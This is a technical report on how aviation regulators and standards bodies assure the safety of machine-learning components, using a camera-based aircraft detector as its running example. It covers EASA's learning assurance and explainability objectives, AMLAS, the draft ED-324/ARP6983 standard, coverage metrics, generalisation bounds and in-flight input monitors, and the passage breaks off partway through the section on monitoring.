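# Explainability, interpretability and data recording in the safety assurance of machine-learning systems

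## Safety assurance, learned models and kinds of explanation

Safety assurance is the planned activities and evidence that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. In aviation, rail, medicine and the car industry, the builders of a product must supply some form of it before the product goes into service. In many of these industries, they present the evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its behaviour fits a set of data. This makes the safety case harder to write, because no engineer specifies the model's behaviour in advance. To partly make up for this, regulators and researchers have proposed using explanations of what the model does and recordings of what it did.

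### A safety case for an aircraft detector

In a joint project in 2020 and 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean studied the use of a neural network to detect other aircraft in images from an onboard camera. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Training sets the weights.

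The top claim of a safety case for this detector might be that it is acceptably safe as an aid to a pilot who flies by day in clear weather. The next level sets out two hazards, a missed aircraft and a false alarm that provokes a needless manoeuvre, with a limit on how often each may happen. The safety case then gives an argument that the detector stays within those limits. The evidence could include results on images not used in training, records of how the team collected and labelled its images, and an analysis of what happens when the lens gets dirty.

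"By day in clear weather" is too loose for this purpose. In its 2024 concept paper for companies seeking approval for machine learning, EASA asks for an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system or learned component is designed to work. EASA uses "ODD" only for the learned component and "operational domain" for the system around it. An ODD lists operating parameters, the range and distribution of each, and the dependencies between them. For the detector, the parameters might be altitude, sun angle and visibility, with a narrower range of visibility at low altitude. Engineers use the ODD to select training and test images, and a monitor can check in flight whether the current input is still within it.

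All of this depends on the engineers having listed the right parameters. In EASA's glossary, a "novelty" is an input that falls within every specified range but should have been excluded by a parameter that the ODD lacks. If nobody thought to include snow on the ground, the detector could receive novelties all winter without the monitor raising an alarm.

### From written requirement to code to test

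Assurance of conventional software starts from a written requirement, such as "The system shall warn the pilot when another aircraft is within one nautical mile and closing." Engineers refine it into more detailed requirements until a programmer can turn each of them into code, and then test the parts as they assemble them. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe this as a life cycle in which developers restate the key safety requirements at every stage and verify the product against them.

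DO-178C is the governing standard for airborne software. Its verification process has 43 objectives, according to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022). Among other things, the standard requires developers to measure whether the tests cover every requirement, and to measure structural coverage, which is whether those same tests exercise all of the code. If no requirements-based test reaches a piece of code, either the requirements or the tests are incomplete, or the program contains a function that nobody asked for.

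Structural coverage has several grades. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. The strictest grade, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, as *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. The warning rule above has two conditions, "within one mile" and "closing". A test with both true and a test with both false satisfy decision coverage, but both tests would still pass if the programmer typed "or" where the requirement has "and". MC/DC requires tests of a near aircraft that is flying away and a distant one that is closing, and either test would expose the mistake.

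*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that high coverage raises confidence in the test results but does not prove that software is correct. Coverage works as evidence because the structure of hand-written code reflects its programmers' intentions. For example, a branch exists because a programmer thought that two situations needed different treatment.

### Why a trained network breaks the chain

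The detector can still have a top-level requirement, such as a minimum share of aircraft that it must find within a given distance. But nobody can write the next layer of requirements, which would specify which arrangements of pixels count as an aircraft. If engineers could write that, they would have little need for machine learning. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, observe that the intended behaviour emerges from training and not from "shall" statements. They add that it is hard to link a requirement directly to its implementation because people cannot read the weights. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, likewise accepts that a stepwise flow-down of requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour.

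Reading the code does not help much either. Cima and colleagues point out that data and code together drive the function of a learned system, whereas code alone used to. The program that runs a network is mostly loops of multiplication and addition, and much the same program could read runway signs if it were given different weights.

Structural coverage fails for a related reason. Nearly every neuron computes on every input, so almost any test runs almost all of the code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* cites an experiment in which one randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage. A developer can therefore meet the structural coverage objective with very little testing and learn almost nothing about unintended behaviour.

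MC/DC does no better. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) finds full coverage either trivial or intractable, depending on the neurons' activation function. Tanh is a smooth curve with no branches, so there is nothing to cover. ReLU outputs zero for negative sums and passes positive ones through, so each neuron is either off or on. A network with *n* neurons therefore has up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, far too many to test in a network of any useful size.

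Some researchers have tried to make the idea work for neural networks. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* proposes criteria modelled on MC/DC, and one such criterion requires tests in which neurons in one layer independently affect each neuron in the next. *Quantitative Projection Coverage* raises an objection that seems right: a condition in hand-written code stands for a situation its programmer had in mind, whereas nobody assigns a meaning to an individual neuron. It proposes measuring how well the data cover the situations the system will meet.

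Sources disagree about how much of the existing requirement-driven framework can be used for machine learning. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) calls it unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems, while *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) suggests that most of it still works for software of middling criticality, with some substitutions. The latter takes a network that reads airport signs through the objectives for design assurance level C, the middle of five levels from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure has no effect on safety). Of the 23 objectives analysed, the developers met 14 directly, covered four by testing the model where the standard expects tests of executable code, and justified the other five by safeguards in the architecture around the network. The count leaves out activities such as planning and source-code verification, which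 machine learning hardly changes. The result does not extend to the top levels, where EASA will at first accept no learned components.

EASA's main substitute is learning assurance, its term for the actions developers take to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Explainability and data recording belong to the same group of requirements.

### What the words mean

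Explainability is the capability to give a person understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results. EASA's definition is similar but adds that the level of detail and the timing must suit the recipient. The main international document on the subject, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, defines explainability as the property that lets a given audience understand the *reasons* for a system's behaviour (ISO/IEC, 2025).

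The two definitions differ in what counts as a reason, though they otherwise look interchangeable. ISO/IEC accept two kinds of reason. A "rationale" identifies causes that actually affected the decision. A "justification" is information sufficient to reach the decision, with no assumption about which causes were at work. Suppose the detector reports an aircraft because it has picked up a vapour trail. A picture with the wings outlined would justify the report, but it would mislead an investigator who wanted to know why the same network missed an aircraft without a trail. Rationales and justifications differ in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually determined the model's output. ISO/IEC allow that an explanation for end users may put comprehension ahead of faithfulness.

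Other terms diverge more openly.

| Term | EASA | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What specialists need from a model, as distinct from what end users need | No distinction from explainability |
| Transparency | Mostly insight into the model's inner design | Communication of appropriate information about the system; outside explainability |
| Post hoc explanation | An explanation of one output | Any explanation that comes from analysing a model after its training or development |
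| Traceability | The ability to follow a data input from sampling and labelling through to the decision | Not a defined term |
| Data recording | Has its own objectives, under explainability | Not a defined term |

The term "transparency" causes the most trouble, because what a company promises by using it depends on which definition its regulator applies. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a data sheet that gives the detector's miss rate and the origin of its training images counts as transparency, even though it does not explain the detector's outputs. An annex to EASA's paper quotes a European Union checklist that treats explainability as one part of transparency, along with traceability and open communication about limitations.

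Safety engineers also need to define traceability more widely than EASA's glossary does, as the ability to follow documented links between requirements, data, training, the deployed model and its test results. Data recording means capturing and keeping operational data from which someone can later reconstruct a system's behaviour. A recording does not explain that behaviour by itself, but without one there may be too little evidence to explain it.

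### Who wants an explanation, and of what

EASA distinguishes four groups of people who need explanations. Developers want to find errors and unwanted bias before release. Certifiers have to decide whether to approve the system. Operators, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, have to decide what to do with an output. Investigators and maintenance staff want to know what the system did earlier. EASA treats the needs of developers, certifiers and investigators together, as development and post-operations explainability, because all of them want detail about the inner workings and usually have time to study it. Operational explainability is for the person using the system while it runs. A developer might spend a week studying a map of neuron activations, but a pilot with an aircraft closing from the left has a few seconds and may be best served by a box around the object and a level of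 confidence.

McDermid and colleagues give a longer list that includes insurers, courts and people affected by a prediction, such as patients. They also distinguish global from local explanations. A global explanation covers the whole model, for instance which image features the detector relies on in general, while a local one covers a single output, for instance why the detector reported an aircraft in a particular frame. Local methods are far more common for complex models, which is awkward for certifiers, who approve the whole model.

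The other division is between models that need a separate explainer and models that do not. In the broader ISO/IEC sense, which most researchers share, a post hoc explanation is produced for a model after training, by a method separate from the model. An inherently interpretable model has a form that a person can read directly. ISO/IEC note that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible, so access to a model's parameters is not enough to make it interpretable.

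An interpretability method is any technique that produces a human-readable account of a trained model or of one of its outputs. The surveys by ISO/IEC and by McDermid and colleagues, together with EASA's examples, cover these main families:

- Perturbation methods, among them LIME and SHAP, alter or hide parts of an input and measure how the output changes.
- Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each input value, and often show the result as a heat map over the image.
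- Surrogate models are simple, readable models that imitate a complex one.
- Visualisation of filters and activations shows what the units inside a network respond to.
- Counterfactual explanations present a similar input for which the model would have given a different output.
- Adversarial examples are small, deliberate changes to an input that cause an error, and they serve more to make a model robust than to explain it.
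- Influence methods pick out the training examples that did most to shape the model's predictions.
- Empirical analysis breaks down a model's errors by type of input, or removes a component to see what gets worse.
- Rationale generation trains a model to output a reason along with its answer.
- Inherently interpretable models, such as a short rule list or a sum of plotted terms, make their own decision process legible.

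Although there are many of these, it is not obvious that a safety case needs any of them. McDermid and colleagues give an example that supports their use. Two networks, trained on intensive-care records, predicted whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. One was right 86.5% of the time and the other 87.1%, so accuracy gave little reason to choose between them. DeepLIFT, a method that scores the importance of each input, then showed marked differences. In the first network, age, gender and ethnicity had almost no importance, while signs that a clinician would check, such as the depth of the patient's breaths, had more. Age and gender were more important in the second network.

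A sceptic could object that the finding can be trusted only as far as DeepLIFT is faithful to the networks. A better test, such as one of accuracy within each age group, might also have revealed any harmful difference without an explanation.

European regulators are now writing their answer into rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a new issue of its concept paper for comment, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human end user may be remote or absent. EASA and its counterparts in other industries have to decide how much explanation safety requires beyond good development and testing.

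## What assurance of the learning process requires, and what it explains

Even if nobody can check a network's weights against written requirements, its developers can still show which data they chose and why, how they trained the model, how it performed on images it was not trained on, and whether the model in the aircraft is the one they tested. Learning assurance requires this evidence. EASA's 2024 concept paper and AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York for building the safety case of a learned component, set out the requirements in the most detail. Neither is mainly intended to explain the model, but some of the evidence they require can be used to answer questions that people often hope to answer with an interpretability method.

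### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with the left arm running from requirements to code and the tests on the right. For a learned component, EASA joins two Vs into a W. In the first, developers work from requirements through data management and training to verification of the trained model. In the second, they convert that model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify the installed version, which EASA calls the inference model. Conventional software in the same system follows an ordinary V in parallel.

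The process consists of numbered objectives. Most come with an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's provisional suggestion for meeting the objective. The numbers here are from Issue 02 of the concept paper. The proposed Issue 03, on which EASA took comments until 12 August 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules). The concept paper is guidance, not law, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already applied it to early certification projects.

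### Requirements

Objective DA-02 asks developers to record every requirement for the learned component. For the aircraft detector, these might include a maximum miss rate, a limit on delay and the ability to detect images from outside the ODD. DA-03 covers the ODD. Its parameters can include weather, altitude and properties of the sensor, such as the camera's contrast or the blur that vibration causes. Developers can make a parameter's range narrower than the whole system's operating conditions, and occasionally they make it wider because the extra data improves the model.

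DA-04 turns the ODD into data quality requirements, which cover data accuracy and resolution, label quality, protection against corruption, and how independent the test data must be of the training data. Under DA-07, experts on the aircraft system and on the learned component review whether the ODD's parameters are correct and complete. This review is the main early check for a missing parameter, such as snow on the ground.

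Some requirements emerge only during development. For example, the detector's developers might decide that a fifth of the training images must show aircraft against cloud, although no requirement for the aircraft mentions cloud. EASA calls these derived requirements and accepts that they may not trace back to any higher-level requirement. DA-08 and DA-09 require the developers to validate them and pass them to the engineers responsible for the system's safety assessment. This lets those engineers see the decisions developers made to work around the break in traceability between requirements and implementation, although it does not repair the break.

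### Data management

Developers collect data in line with the ODD (DM-01), check the labels (DM-02), and document each step of cleaning and preparation (DM-03 to DM-05). If real images are scarce, they may rotate or crop existing ones or add synthetic ones. They then divide the data into three sets (DM-06). They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between candidate models, and they hold back the test set until verification.

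DM-07 is the objective that does most to explain why the developers chose the data they did. It requires them to verify the data throughout, and EASA suggests checks on five qualities:

- Completeness: the data reach every part of the ODD.
- Representativeness: the data follow the right distribution, so that common conditions are common in the data set too.
- Accuracy: the team has looked for sensor errors, labelling errors and biases, including those that come from relying on a single source.
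- Traceability: the team can follow each data set back to its source and reproduce every operation on the way.
- Independence: for safety-related uses, the test set shares no data point with the other two.

Completeness is hard to establish when the ODD has many parameters. EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of parameter bands, and counting the data points in each box. If the detector's ODD had ten parameters with five bands each, there would be 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, boxes. A million images could fill at most about a tenth of them. Developers would have to use coarser bands or argue that many combinations do not matter, and both options require judgement.

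Images raise a further problem for representativeness. A standard statistical test can compare the spread of altitudes in the data with the spread in real flights, but EASA points out that nobody can list all possible backgrounds. The first CoDANN report, which EASA and Daedalean published in 2020, proposes a separate function, a "distribution discriminator", that takes a data set and returns the probability that the data come from the intended distribution. Developers can verify this function with fairly little effort, because they need examples from inside and outside the distribution but no labels. However, they would then be relying on one more component that has to be correct.

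EASA also managed a two-year research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's notice about the final report, the project aimed to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. EASA describes the project's subjects as generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness.

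The project's interim report offered several tools for assessing whether a data set is complete. Principal component analysis, for example, compresses the data into a plot of two or three dimensions, where a gap may point to missing examples and a dense cluster to too many similar ones. An even plot proves little, however, because there may be a gap in the dimensions it leaves out. An entropy-based measure can identify regions so complex that the data set probably has too few examples of them. The project concluded that developers have to assess completeness case by case, with several methods and, usually, a lot of expert judgement.

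*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) similarly criticizes EASA's framework as a whole for setting objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them. This gives developers freedom, but two teams could meet DM-07 with evidence of very different strength.

### Training, and the promise about unseen data

Before training starts, developers describe the model's architecture (LM-01) and set requirements for the training process (LM-02). These requirements include the choice of model and learning algorithm, the function that training minimises, acceptable levels of stability, and the "explainability capabilities of the selected model". Developers therefore have to consider explainability when they choose a model, although LM-02 sets no minimum level. They must also confirm that the model does not keep learning in service.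 If they rely on the training software or hardware as part of their evidence, they have to qualify it (LM-03).

LM-04 is the most mathematical of the objectives. It calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the model may perform in operation than it did in development. EASA defines the generalisation gap as

G = |E_out − E_in|

where E_in is the error on the training data and E_out is the expected error in operation. A bound has the form

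P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

which means that the gap is smaller than ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ. The probability is over the different training sets that developers might have drawn.

The classic bound uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the family is. With *N* training examples, EASA gives the bound as

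G < √[(d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

More data tightens the bound and a more flexible model loosens it. The bound is close to useless for a neural network. Suppose *d* is one million, a modest figure for a network that processes images. With a million training images, the formula limits the gap to 0.83, where an error rate of 1 means every answer is wrong. With 100 million images, the limit is 0.23. Reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 120 billion images. EASA, citing the 2020 CoDANN report, accepts that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data.

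Developers can instead derive a bound from the test results, and this bound does not depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, if developers test a fixed model on *n* independent examples, its measured error rate lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its true error rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a δ of 0.001, ten thousand images give a margin of about two percentage points, while a margin of 0.1 percentage points requires about 3.8 million images.

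The inequality also assumes that the test images are independent and come from the same distribution as the images in operation. Successive video frames of the same aircraft are not independent, so 10,000 frames from 50 encounters support a much weaker claim than 10,000 independent images would. The LM-04 figure is therefore no more reliable than the evidence for DM-07.

The remaining training objectives produce a record of what the team did. Developers keep the training curves and validation results (LM-05). They document any later optimisation that could change the model's behaviour, such as removing connections or storing weights at lower precision, and assess its effect (LM-06). They show that they can reproduce the training and that they chose a type of model with suitable complexity (LM-07). EASA allows a simpler model with a somewhat larger error if it still meets its performance targets,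 partly because simpler models are easier to explain.

### Verifying the trained model

To begin verification, the team measures the model's performance on the test set and feeds the result back into the safety assessment (LM-09). It also checks the generalisation bounds against the test set (LM-14) and analyses errors on the training data to find systematic ones (LM-08). If the model falls short and the team improves it in response, the test set may no longer be valid because it has guided development. The team may then have to collect a new one, which for an aircraft detector could mean more flights.

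Other objectives test for weaknesses that an average score would hide. LM-11 concerns whether training still produces much the same model if the team replaces some training images, adds a few labelling errors or starts from different random weights. For LM-12, the team applies small disturbances, such as sensor noise, to inputs across the whole ODD. LM-13 adds harsher tests with snow or fog, images from outside the ODD, and adversarial examples. A program can search for an input that makes the detector fail, and the team can then add it to the training data and retrain.

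EASA sees promise in formal methods, which prove mathematically that a model has some property, but considers them limited to local evaluations for now. A proof may show that the detector's output stays the same for every tiny change to one image, but it doesn't cover other images.

The team also has to confirm that verification is complete (LM-16), and EASA asks for tests that cover all pairs of ODD parameters. This is sensible because the ten parameters, with five bands each, give 1,125 pairs of bands to cover, against 9.8 million full combinations. However, a detector could pass the tests in snow with a low sun, in snow with a banking aircraft, and in a low sun with a banking aircraft, and still fail when all three conditions occur together.

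### From the trained model to the aircraft

A model that passed its tests on a workstation has to run on a small computer in an aircraft. Developers freeze the weights, remove the parts used only for training, convert the file to another format and may change the arithmetic. Under IMP-04 they identify each change and validate its effect, and under IMP-06 they verify that the model has kept its earlier properties. IMP-07 covers differences between the two platforms, including those between mathematical libraries. The developers then repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the inference model (IMP-08 to IMP-10), and test it in place with the real sensors (IMP-11). EASA notes that graphics processors will need their own guidance, because existing hardware guidance does not account for features such as unpredictable timing.

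The team can finish DM-08 only then. This final check of the data reassesses the ODD and confirms that the test set covers it. With IMP-12, which does for the installed component what LM-16 does for the trained model, this makes up what EASA calls "verification of verification". These checks are meant to build confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. They replace structural coverage analysis, but they check whether the developers' work is complete, not what the network has learned.

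### AMLAS: six stages and six arguments

Under EASA's process, developers work through a list of objectives and assemble the results into a case for approval themselves. AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, starts from the safety case. Each of its six stages has an argument pattern, a template of claims that developers fill in with their own evidence. Together, the arguments form the safety case for the learned component, which becomes part of the safety case for the whole system.

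1. Scoping fixes the system, its environment and the safety requirements that the learned component has to carry. The argument sets out the main claim, that the component meets those requirements in that environment.
2. Safety requirements translates them into terms that a model can meet. "Warn the pilot in time" might become a minimum detection rate for aircraft above a certain size in the image, and a requirement to maintain that rate over a range of sun angles. The argument is that nothing important was lost in translation.
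3. Data management sets requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data, and gives a justification for them. The argument is that the data are good enough to produce and test a model that meets its safety requirements.
4. Model learning produces the model and a log of the developers' choices. The argument is that those choices were appropriate and that the model meets its safety requirements on the team's internal test data.
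5. Model verification uses data that the development team has not seen, and may also use formal methods. The argument is that the model meets its safety requirements on these data too.
6. Model deployment puts the model into the system and tests the two together. The developers keep a log of erroneous behaviour, so that the rest of the system can be designed to tolerate it. The argument is that the safety requirements from the scoping stage still hold after integration.

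AMLAS overlaps heavily with EASA's content. The main difference is that AMLAS makes the reasons explicit. An assessor who reads that 20% of the images show aircraft against cloud can follow the argument back to a requirement about cloud, and from there to the hazard of a missed aircraft. A list of completed objectives could contain the same information, but the assessor might have to piece it together from several documents. But a well-written argument can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. For generalisation, AMLAS relies on separate rounds of testing, while EASA also asks for a mathematical bound. AMLAS loses little by not requiring one, because the theoretical bounds are so loose.

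### The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Developers and regulators would benefit from a shared standard for learned components, like DO-178C for conventional software. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been working on one since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues list AMLAS among its influences, along with a French white paper on machine learning in certified systems and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products.

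The standard is behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, reports that SAE members submitted about 1,800 comments in a first ballot that ended in April 2025. On 1 August, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a public consultation. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, showed it as a draft with a new target of 31 December. Supporting material, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due by the middle of 2027.

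The draft shares the W shape and the term "learning assurance" with EASA's process, and it follows a similar sequence of activities, from requirements through data and model design to implementation. Its first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will apply up to design assurance level C, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the two most critical levels.

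It is less clear how the standard will treat explainability. The committee's 2021 statement of concerns listed explainability among the problems that existing standards could not handle, and the 2025 presentation repeated that people cannot directly understand the design of a complex model. But neither the presentation nor the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues describes a separate process for providing explanations. Human factors are outside the first issue's scope, and a separate report on them is still in draft, so guidance on explanations for pilots and controllers will probably have to come from elsewhere. The presentation also treats machine-learning safety as a matter of whether the model reaches certain performance thresholds with an acceptable error rate. On that view, an explanation is useful if it helps to establish performance, but it is not required for its own sake. The published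 text could still include an objective on explainability.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned instead that the standard emphasises the development process over the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report six characteristics for which the FAA expects requirements and evidence: precision, behaviour inside and outside the ODD, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. A developer can establish all six without knowing how the model works internally. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA asks for AI decisions that people can understand *or* oversee, which does not rule out a system that nobody can fully explain.

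The FAA has already agreed on how to approve one such system, a small neural network that Collins Aerospace used in place of a slow conventional algorithm to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins first submitted a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then settled on a means of compliance, which the FAA documented in an approved issue paper, its instrument for novel cases. Evidence about data, training and performance can therefore sometimes be enough. But this case was easy because the function was at level D, the pilot could ignore the advice, and the older algorithm presumably gave the developers something to compare the network's answers with. No such algorithm exists for recognising an aircraft in a photograph.

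### Which needs for explanation the frameworks meet

The table compares six needs with the evidence that EASA's learning assurance and AMLAS produce. It leaves out EASA's separate objectives for explainability and data recording.

| Need | What the frameworks supply | Is the need met? |
|---|---|---|
| Why this data? | Data requirements and the reasons for them, checks against the ODD, a record of each processing step | Met, if the developer trained the model |
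| How well does the model generalise? | Results on independent test data, with a statistical margin | Partly met: the figure holds only if test data resemble real operation |
| Where does it fail? | Tests with noise, edge cases and images from outside the ODD; in AMLAS, a log of erroneous behaviour | Partly met: limited to conditions that somebody thought to test |
| Why did it give this output? | Performance figures for whole sets of inputs | Left open |
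| Did it learn an unintended rule? | Checks for bias in the data, analysis of errors, adversarial tests | Partly met: a rule that also works on the test data can escape |
| What happened in an incident? | The exact version of the model that was in service | Partly met: nobody can re-run the model without a recording of its inputs |

The best result in the table has an exception when developers start from a model that another company has trained, as many do. EASA then requires them to prepare only a test set and lets them rely on the supplier's documentation for most of the training objectives. If the documentation is poor, the developer must meet those objectives itself and may have no access to the original data. The developer could then show how well the model performs but not why its training images were chosen.

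The frameworks leave this need unmet because of the kind of evidence they collect. Test results describe groups of inputs. If the detector finds 97% of aircraft in haze, a pilot knows roughly how far to trust it in haze, but an engineer looking at one missed aircraft learns only that it was among the 3%. More testing would make the percentage more precise but would not explain why the detector missed that aircraft.

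It is harder to judge whether learning assurance would catch unintended rules. A detector might respond to vapour trails because most of the aircraft in its training images had them. If the developers collected their test images on the same routes, the detector will score well on them for the same wrong reason. The team could notice this in several ways during learning assurance. An expert might name vapour trails as an ODD parameter, the check for reliance on a single source might lead the team to collect images on other routes, or the error analysis might show that the detector mostly misses aircraft without trails. Any of these could work without an interpretability method, but they all depend on someone suspecting that the detector relies on trails, or on the data including enough aircraft without them.

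EASA acknowledges that its W-shaped process may not make a model's inner design sufficiently transparent, especially for neural networks. It relies on explainability to strengthen the evidence that the model has no unintended function. It also regards learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, since an explanation is of little practical use without confidence in the model's performance.

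The admission is important because it comes from the regulator that designed the process, but it does not show that explanation makes a system safer. EASA gives no example of a hazardous model that would pass every learning assurance objective but be exposed by an interpretability method. The vapour-trail detector could be one, if the method was faithful enough to point to the trail and somebody understood the result. EASA has nevertheless decided to require explanation through a separate set of objectives.

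## The view that explanation must be required separately

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA argues for separate explainability objectives because engineers, certifiers and investigators need to know more about a model than how well it performs. It says learning assurance does not give them enough insight into the design. It expects this need to arise at every level of automation, from software that sharpens a pilot's view to software that acts without supervision. How strictly the objectives apply will depend mainly on how critical the function is.

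### Why good test results may not be enough

The argument starts from the limits of testing. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, points out that no finite test set can show that a network is correct over a large input space. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes the second CoDANN report, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic", and takes this to mean that a network may not give the same output for the same input. That is misleading for the aircraft detector, because a network with frozen weights normally gives the same output each time. The statistical part is inferring how the network will perform on untested images from its results on tested ones.

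An explanation could help with that step because it may reveal a fault before the fault causes an error. The detector that relies on vapour trails could pass every test, but a heat map of a single correct detection might show that the network used the trail and ignored the wings. The engineers would then know they needed images of aircraft without trails.

The best argument for requiring explanations is probably that they clarify why a model behaves as it does, and not only how well it did on past tests. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares them to structural inspection for this reason. An engineer looks for cracks in a wing even if it has carried every load so far. *Explainability*, a page of assurance guidance from the University of York, where AMLAS was developed, sets the objective of being able to explain a system's decisions "when required". It does so partly because developers may need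 explanations to correct errors during training.

*Explainable AI* also gives the counter-argument that a perfect model would never fail, so nobody would need to understand its internal mechanisms to certify it. This is true but not very helpful, since nobody can show that a model is perfect. A better objection is that certification does not require perfection. If the safety case allows the detector to miss one aircraft in a thousand, enough independent and representative data could support that figure without any explanation. The case for explanation is strongest when such data are scarce, or when engineers have reason to doubt that the data are representative.

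Formal proof is another way to go beyond testing, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes an early success. Reluplex, a program for verifying neural networks, proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Those networks take in a few numbers, such as the distance and heading of the other aircraft, so engineers could state exactly what they wanted to prove, which they could not do for an aircraft in a camera image.

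### Who needs an explanation, and of what

EXP-01 requires the developer to list everyone other than the end user who needs an explanation at any stage of the system's life, along with their roles, their responsibilities and the expertise the developer expects them to have. Expertise matters because a maintenance engineer, for example, could mistake a heat map of the pixels that affected the output for a picture of where the aircraft is.

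Under EXP-02, the developer describes what each of these people needs. EASA suggests that explanations should support at least three goals:

- A stronger link between input and output. For the detector, this could mean evidence that the shape of an aircraft, and not its trail, causes a detection.
- Detection of residual bias, in either the trained model or the inference model. The detector might still be worse at finding dark gliders than white airliners after the team has checked its data.
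- Absence of unintended behaviour. For example, the detector should not report a reflection in the windscreen as traffic.

Under EXP-03, the developer should then identify and document methods that meet these needs. The methods can explain the whole model, a single output or both. For the whole model, EASA points to visualisation of the network's filters, generative methods (which can create images that strongly activate a chosen unit) and maximally activating inputs (the images that activate it most). For a single output, it mentions saliency maps (heat maps of the pixels that matter most), visualisation of activations, and local approximation (fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input). All of these methods come from the joint project with Daedalean.

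The detector's developers might plan the following:

| Who | What they need to find out | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's data scientists | Does the detector rely on wings and fuselages, or on vapour trails? | Saliency maps for a sample of correct detections |
| Certifiers | Does any part of the network respond to things unrelated to aircraft? | Maximally activating inputs |
| Maintenance engineers | Did a scratch on the lens cause this false alarm? | Saliency map for the recorded frame |
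| Accident investigators | Which features of this image led the detector to miss the aircraft? | Local approximation around the recorded frame |

The third goal is much harder to reach than the other two. An explanation can reveal an unintended behaviour, but it is hard to see how a set of explanations could show that there are none. Suppose an engineer inspects 300 heat maps, chosen at random from the detector's outputs, and finds nothing suspicious. Even if every map is faithful and the engineer never overlooks a fault, this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of outputs have a fault visible in a heat map. Explanations of single outputs therefore have the same sampling problem as tests, although each may reveal more than a pass or a fail. Explanations of the whole model could in principle avoid this problem. But a large network has very many units, and an engineer who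 looks at the images that activate one unit still has to guess what those images have in common.

EASA also sets out which objectives a team must revisit when it reuses a model. If the team installs the detector on a new type of aircraft, it has to reconsider its choice of explanation methods. If it only moves the detector to a different onboard computer, EASA expects no change to EXP-01, EXP-02 or EXP-03. This is a little surprising, because the second goal covers the inference model, and new hardware can change the arithmetic. A cautious team would repeat some of its explanations on the new computer and check that they match the originals.

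### Confidence and monitoring

EXP-04 to EXP-07 deal with what the system can report about itself in flight. Under EXP-04, it must be able to give a confidence level for an output, based on actual measurements or an estimate of its uncertainty. For example, the detector might assign 90% confidence to a box around a distant object. That figure is meaningful only if it is calibrated, so that about nine in ten boxes marked 90% contain an aircraft.

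The other three objectives require monitors. EXP-05 covers the inputs, which must stay within the ODD in both range and distribution. A monitor can check the range on a single frame, for instance by measuring its brightness, but it needs many frames to check the distribution. If the developers assumed that the sun would be low on one flight in ten, a company that sells sunset tours could exceed that share on its first day even if every frame was within range.

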